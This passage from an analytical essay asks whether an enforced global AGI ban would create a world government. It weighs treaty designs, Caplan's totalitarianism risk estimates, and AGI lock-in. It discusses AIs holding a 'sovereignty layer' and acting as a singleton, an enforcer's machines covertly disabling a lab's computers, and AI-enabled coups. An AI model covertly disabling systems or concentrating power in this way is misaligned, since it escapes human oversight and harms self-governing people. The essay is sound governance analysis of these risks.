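The simplest reason not to call the authority a world government is that it would govern only AI. Countries would keep their taxes, courts, armies, schools and police, and most people would never deal with the inspectors. None of the designs meets Falk's minimum for a world government. The draft treaty has central leadership and enforceable rules, but it lets countries keep their armies, and its judges are parties to the disputes they decide.

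International bodies already have binding powers over particular subjects. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on a country that has left a treaty, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test, and few people call it a world government. European Union law overrides national law in the areas member countries have handed over to it, but they are still states. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

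People have also been too quick in the past to claim that regulating technology would require a world government. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander repeats a story he could not trace about a Washington insider who found it infuriating to work with Silicon Valley. Whenever the insider proposed a regulation he thought was obvious, the technologists objected that only a world dictatorship could enforce it.

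### Supreme on that subject

The argument that whoever ran the ban would be a world government starts with Weber's point that a state isn't defined by its aims. The world government Einstein proposed would also have had few duties, but it would have controlled the weapons that decided wars. If an AGI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, the only party allowed to have one would hold the equivalent of those weapons, and other countries would not be its equals even if they kept their tanks and police.

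A ban would be harder to leave than the European Union. Britain left the Union in 2020 and kept its industries and laboratories. Under the draft treaty, a country that leaves loses much of its AI industry and remains a legitimate target, and under an imposed ban it cannot leave. The authority would also bind countries that never agreed to the ban, which is very unusual for a treaty but normal for a state, since a state does not need each citizen's consent.

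The ban's scope might not stay narrow, either. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the technical body immediately tighten the training limits, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research for 30 days, after which the council has to approve. Its authors expect that the research restrictions may spread to other approaches to AI, and concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. Each extension might be sensible, because a ban that ignored new methods would fail, but the authority would itself decide how much power it needed.

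Plan A goes much further into ordinary life, because its AIs do most of the work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs in 2036 and 2037, and countries use tradable permits for computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Astral Codex Ten describes a further rule that confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor, so that neither power can outgrow and crush the other. By that stage, an agreement on chips would also govern most of what the economy produces and limit how fast each country could grow richer.

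In the story's last step, around 2040, people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, and governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still make day-to-day policy, but the AIs control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for a coup. If those AIs act as one agency, or settle their differences among themselves, the result looks very like a singleton, reached by consent from a plan that started with no regulator.

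A permanent ban need not widen the enforcer's remit in this way. If the ban kept AI weak everywhere, AI would stay out of much of the economy, so authority over AI would matter less. The danger of a widening remit is greatest if the enforcer keeps using powerful AI or licenses it to others.

### A democracy that refuses

Suppose an elected government has joined a ban, and its supreme court later rules that foreign inspectors need a warrant from a local judge to enter university laboratories or read unpublished research. Parliament backs the court. An informer then reports that one laboratory is working on a forbidden training method.

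Under the draft treaty, Washington and Beijing could call for an inspection, and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It would have a say only in who they were. If it obeyed its own court and refused, the council could call for sanctions or demand its chips. The draft requires credible evidence of forbidden work before anyone uses force, and refusal alone does not count as that evidence. But a country that already believed the informer might think the refusal was enough and bomb the laboratory before the council had reviewed anything.

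The country would still hold elections and collect its own taxes, but its highest court could no longer decide who may search a building on its soil. If the US Supreme Court made the same ruling, which is quite possible given how American law protects research and publication, the United States could veto the inspection. The only difference between the two cases is that the United States has more power, so it is hard to call the arrangement a partnership of equals.

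Plan A has no text to apply. The research would normally be public, so there would be less to search for. If the government still refused, the two powers, which together control its supply of chips, could cut that supply off. The outcome would depend on how much the country mattered to each power. The country might do better than under the draft if one power took its side, and worse if both had lost patience with it.

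A single enforcer might not ask. Its machines could read the laboratory's files and disable the computers, perhaps without anyone learning why they had failed. The court's ruling would still stand but have no effect. The country would no longer be governing itself on this subject, even if the enforcer had been right about the laboratory.

The answer therefore depends on how the ban is designed. Plan A starts as a bargain between two powers and would become a government only if it reached its later stages. The draft treaty creates a government, limited to one subject, over every country except the two that run it. A single enforcer with an AGI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if nobody could threaten it and it could control more than AI, even if it chose not to. It is less clear whether Weber would have called it a state, since he required a successful claim to *legitimate* force, and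 people who had never accepted the enforcer might regard it as an occupying army.

An existing government could run an imposed ban under its present constitution, without creating a new institution. Bostrom remarks that one dominant superpower could in theory supply the global governance that a vulnerable world would need. That government's own voters might control it, but 95% of the people subject to the ban would have no vote.

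### If everyone is under one authority

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government would make lasting totalitarianism much more likely. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, he notes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not stay the same for long. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors ruled less harshly. Such regimes also had richer and freer neighbours, which made their failures obvious to their people and even to their leaders. A world government would have no neighbours, which would remove the second of these pressures for change.

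Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He lowers the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. These are personal guesses that no data could settle, so the differences between them matter more than the exact figures.

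The number of governments greatly affects the risk that all of humanity lives under tyranny. Suppose every government has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical. With one world government, that risk is 10%. With ten independent governments of equal size, the average share of people living under tyranny is still 10%, but the chance that all ten governments are tyrannical at once is one in ten billion. Real governments copy and conquer one another, so the true chance would be much higher. Still, in nearly every case at least one government would not be tyrannical, and it could take in refugees or show that another way of living works.

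Bostrom makes the same point about singletons. If one state adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it, invade it, or inspire its people to change it, and some of its people can emigrate. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that a world government would be worth having only if it overrode some of the world's diversity, and that dissenting minorities would fare worse under it than they do within nations.

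An authority that dealt only with AI would leave most of these protections in place. Countries could still compete over schools, taxes and freedom of speech, and their citizens could still move. Only people who wanted to build advanced AI would have no country to move to. Caplan's argument therefore applies to a ban mainly because the authority might extend its powers beyond AI, or somebody might seize it and use its AGI for other purposes.

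### Lock-in

Caplan's other pressure, the death of leaders, could disappear too. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) conclude that an institution run by AGIs could probably keep one set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, if it had overwhelming power and its builders had solved alignment.

Human institutions change because their members die and each generation reads the founding rules a little differently. A computer can keep an exact copy of an AGI and check later copies against it. If three stored copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of developing the same error, the chance that at least two develop it is about three in a trillion, so a majority vote almost always recovers the original. When a new question arises, the institution can restart the original AGI and ask it. The AGIs that serve as the institution's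 officials and police would share its goals, so they would not plot against it, and copies in many places would survive a local disaster.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a possibility and do not predict that it will happen. The preserved goals could be good, or could include a rule that lets people vote to change everything else. Bostrom also thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other technologies let it prevent every challenge from within.

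Kant expected a world despotism to collapse because laws weaken with distance. But an enforcer whose machines were equally present everywhere would not have that problem.

A permanent ban with a constant yearly risk of failure will eventually fail. The surest way to push that risk towards zero is to remove succession, changes of mind and outside rivals, which are also the ways people have escaped bad governments. A ban with an end date, or one that an outside body could switch off, would be less dangerous if it went wrong but more likely to let an AGI through.

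Some theorists think the fear of tyranny is exaggerated. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government might be more plausible and more desirable than most philosophers assume. Bostrom notes that a singleton could be as varied inside as a liberal democracy, and could deliberately keep different societies going within it as a safeguard. He also thinks that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably accept a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. That comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the ban, which is what the ban's supporters and opponents disagree about most.

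### Races concentrate power too

Supporters of a ban reply that power would not be spread out without one either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few company executives or government officials could end up controlling the most capable AIs. Few organisations build such systems now, and rising costs may reduce the number further. Once AIs do AI research better than people, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its head could demand exclusive use of the results, citing security. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent AIs, all helping that person seize power.

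If a race leads there, the world may get a singleton whether or not anybody wants one. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that a decisive lead in AI could produce one. He suggests that creating one in advance, by agreement, might divide the benefits more fairly than waiting for somebody to win.

The reply supports an early treaty much better than a pivotal act, because whoever carries out a pivotal act has already won the race. Everything in *AI-Enabled Coups* about an executive with exclusive access to the strongest AI applies to the enforcer, who would also have a continuing reason to keep that access exclusive. An imposed ban might prevent many other people from seizing power, but the group imposing it would have to be able to seize power itself.

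### What governments are discussing now

No government is proposing anything like these authorities. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", with principles on matters such as human oversight and incident reporting. Such principles would leave each government to judge its own conduct.

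In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). They are to set up internal safety teams and hire their own outside auditors by the end of the year. Judged by the same test as the other designs, the accord gives nobody the power to compel an inspection and lets any company leave.

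Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and elections. Later, the two governments would open secure channels between senior officials and confidentially report their most dangerous systems to each other every year. A council that could order inspections would come only after further stages. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. A developer that built an AGI first and used it to impose a ban could skip these steps, because it would not need anyone to agree.
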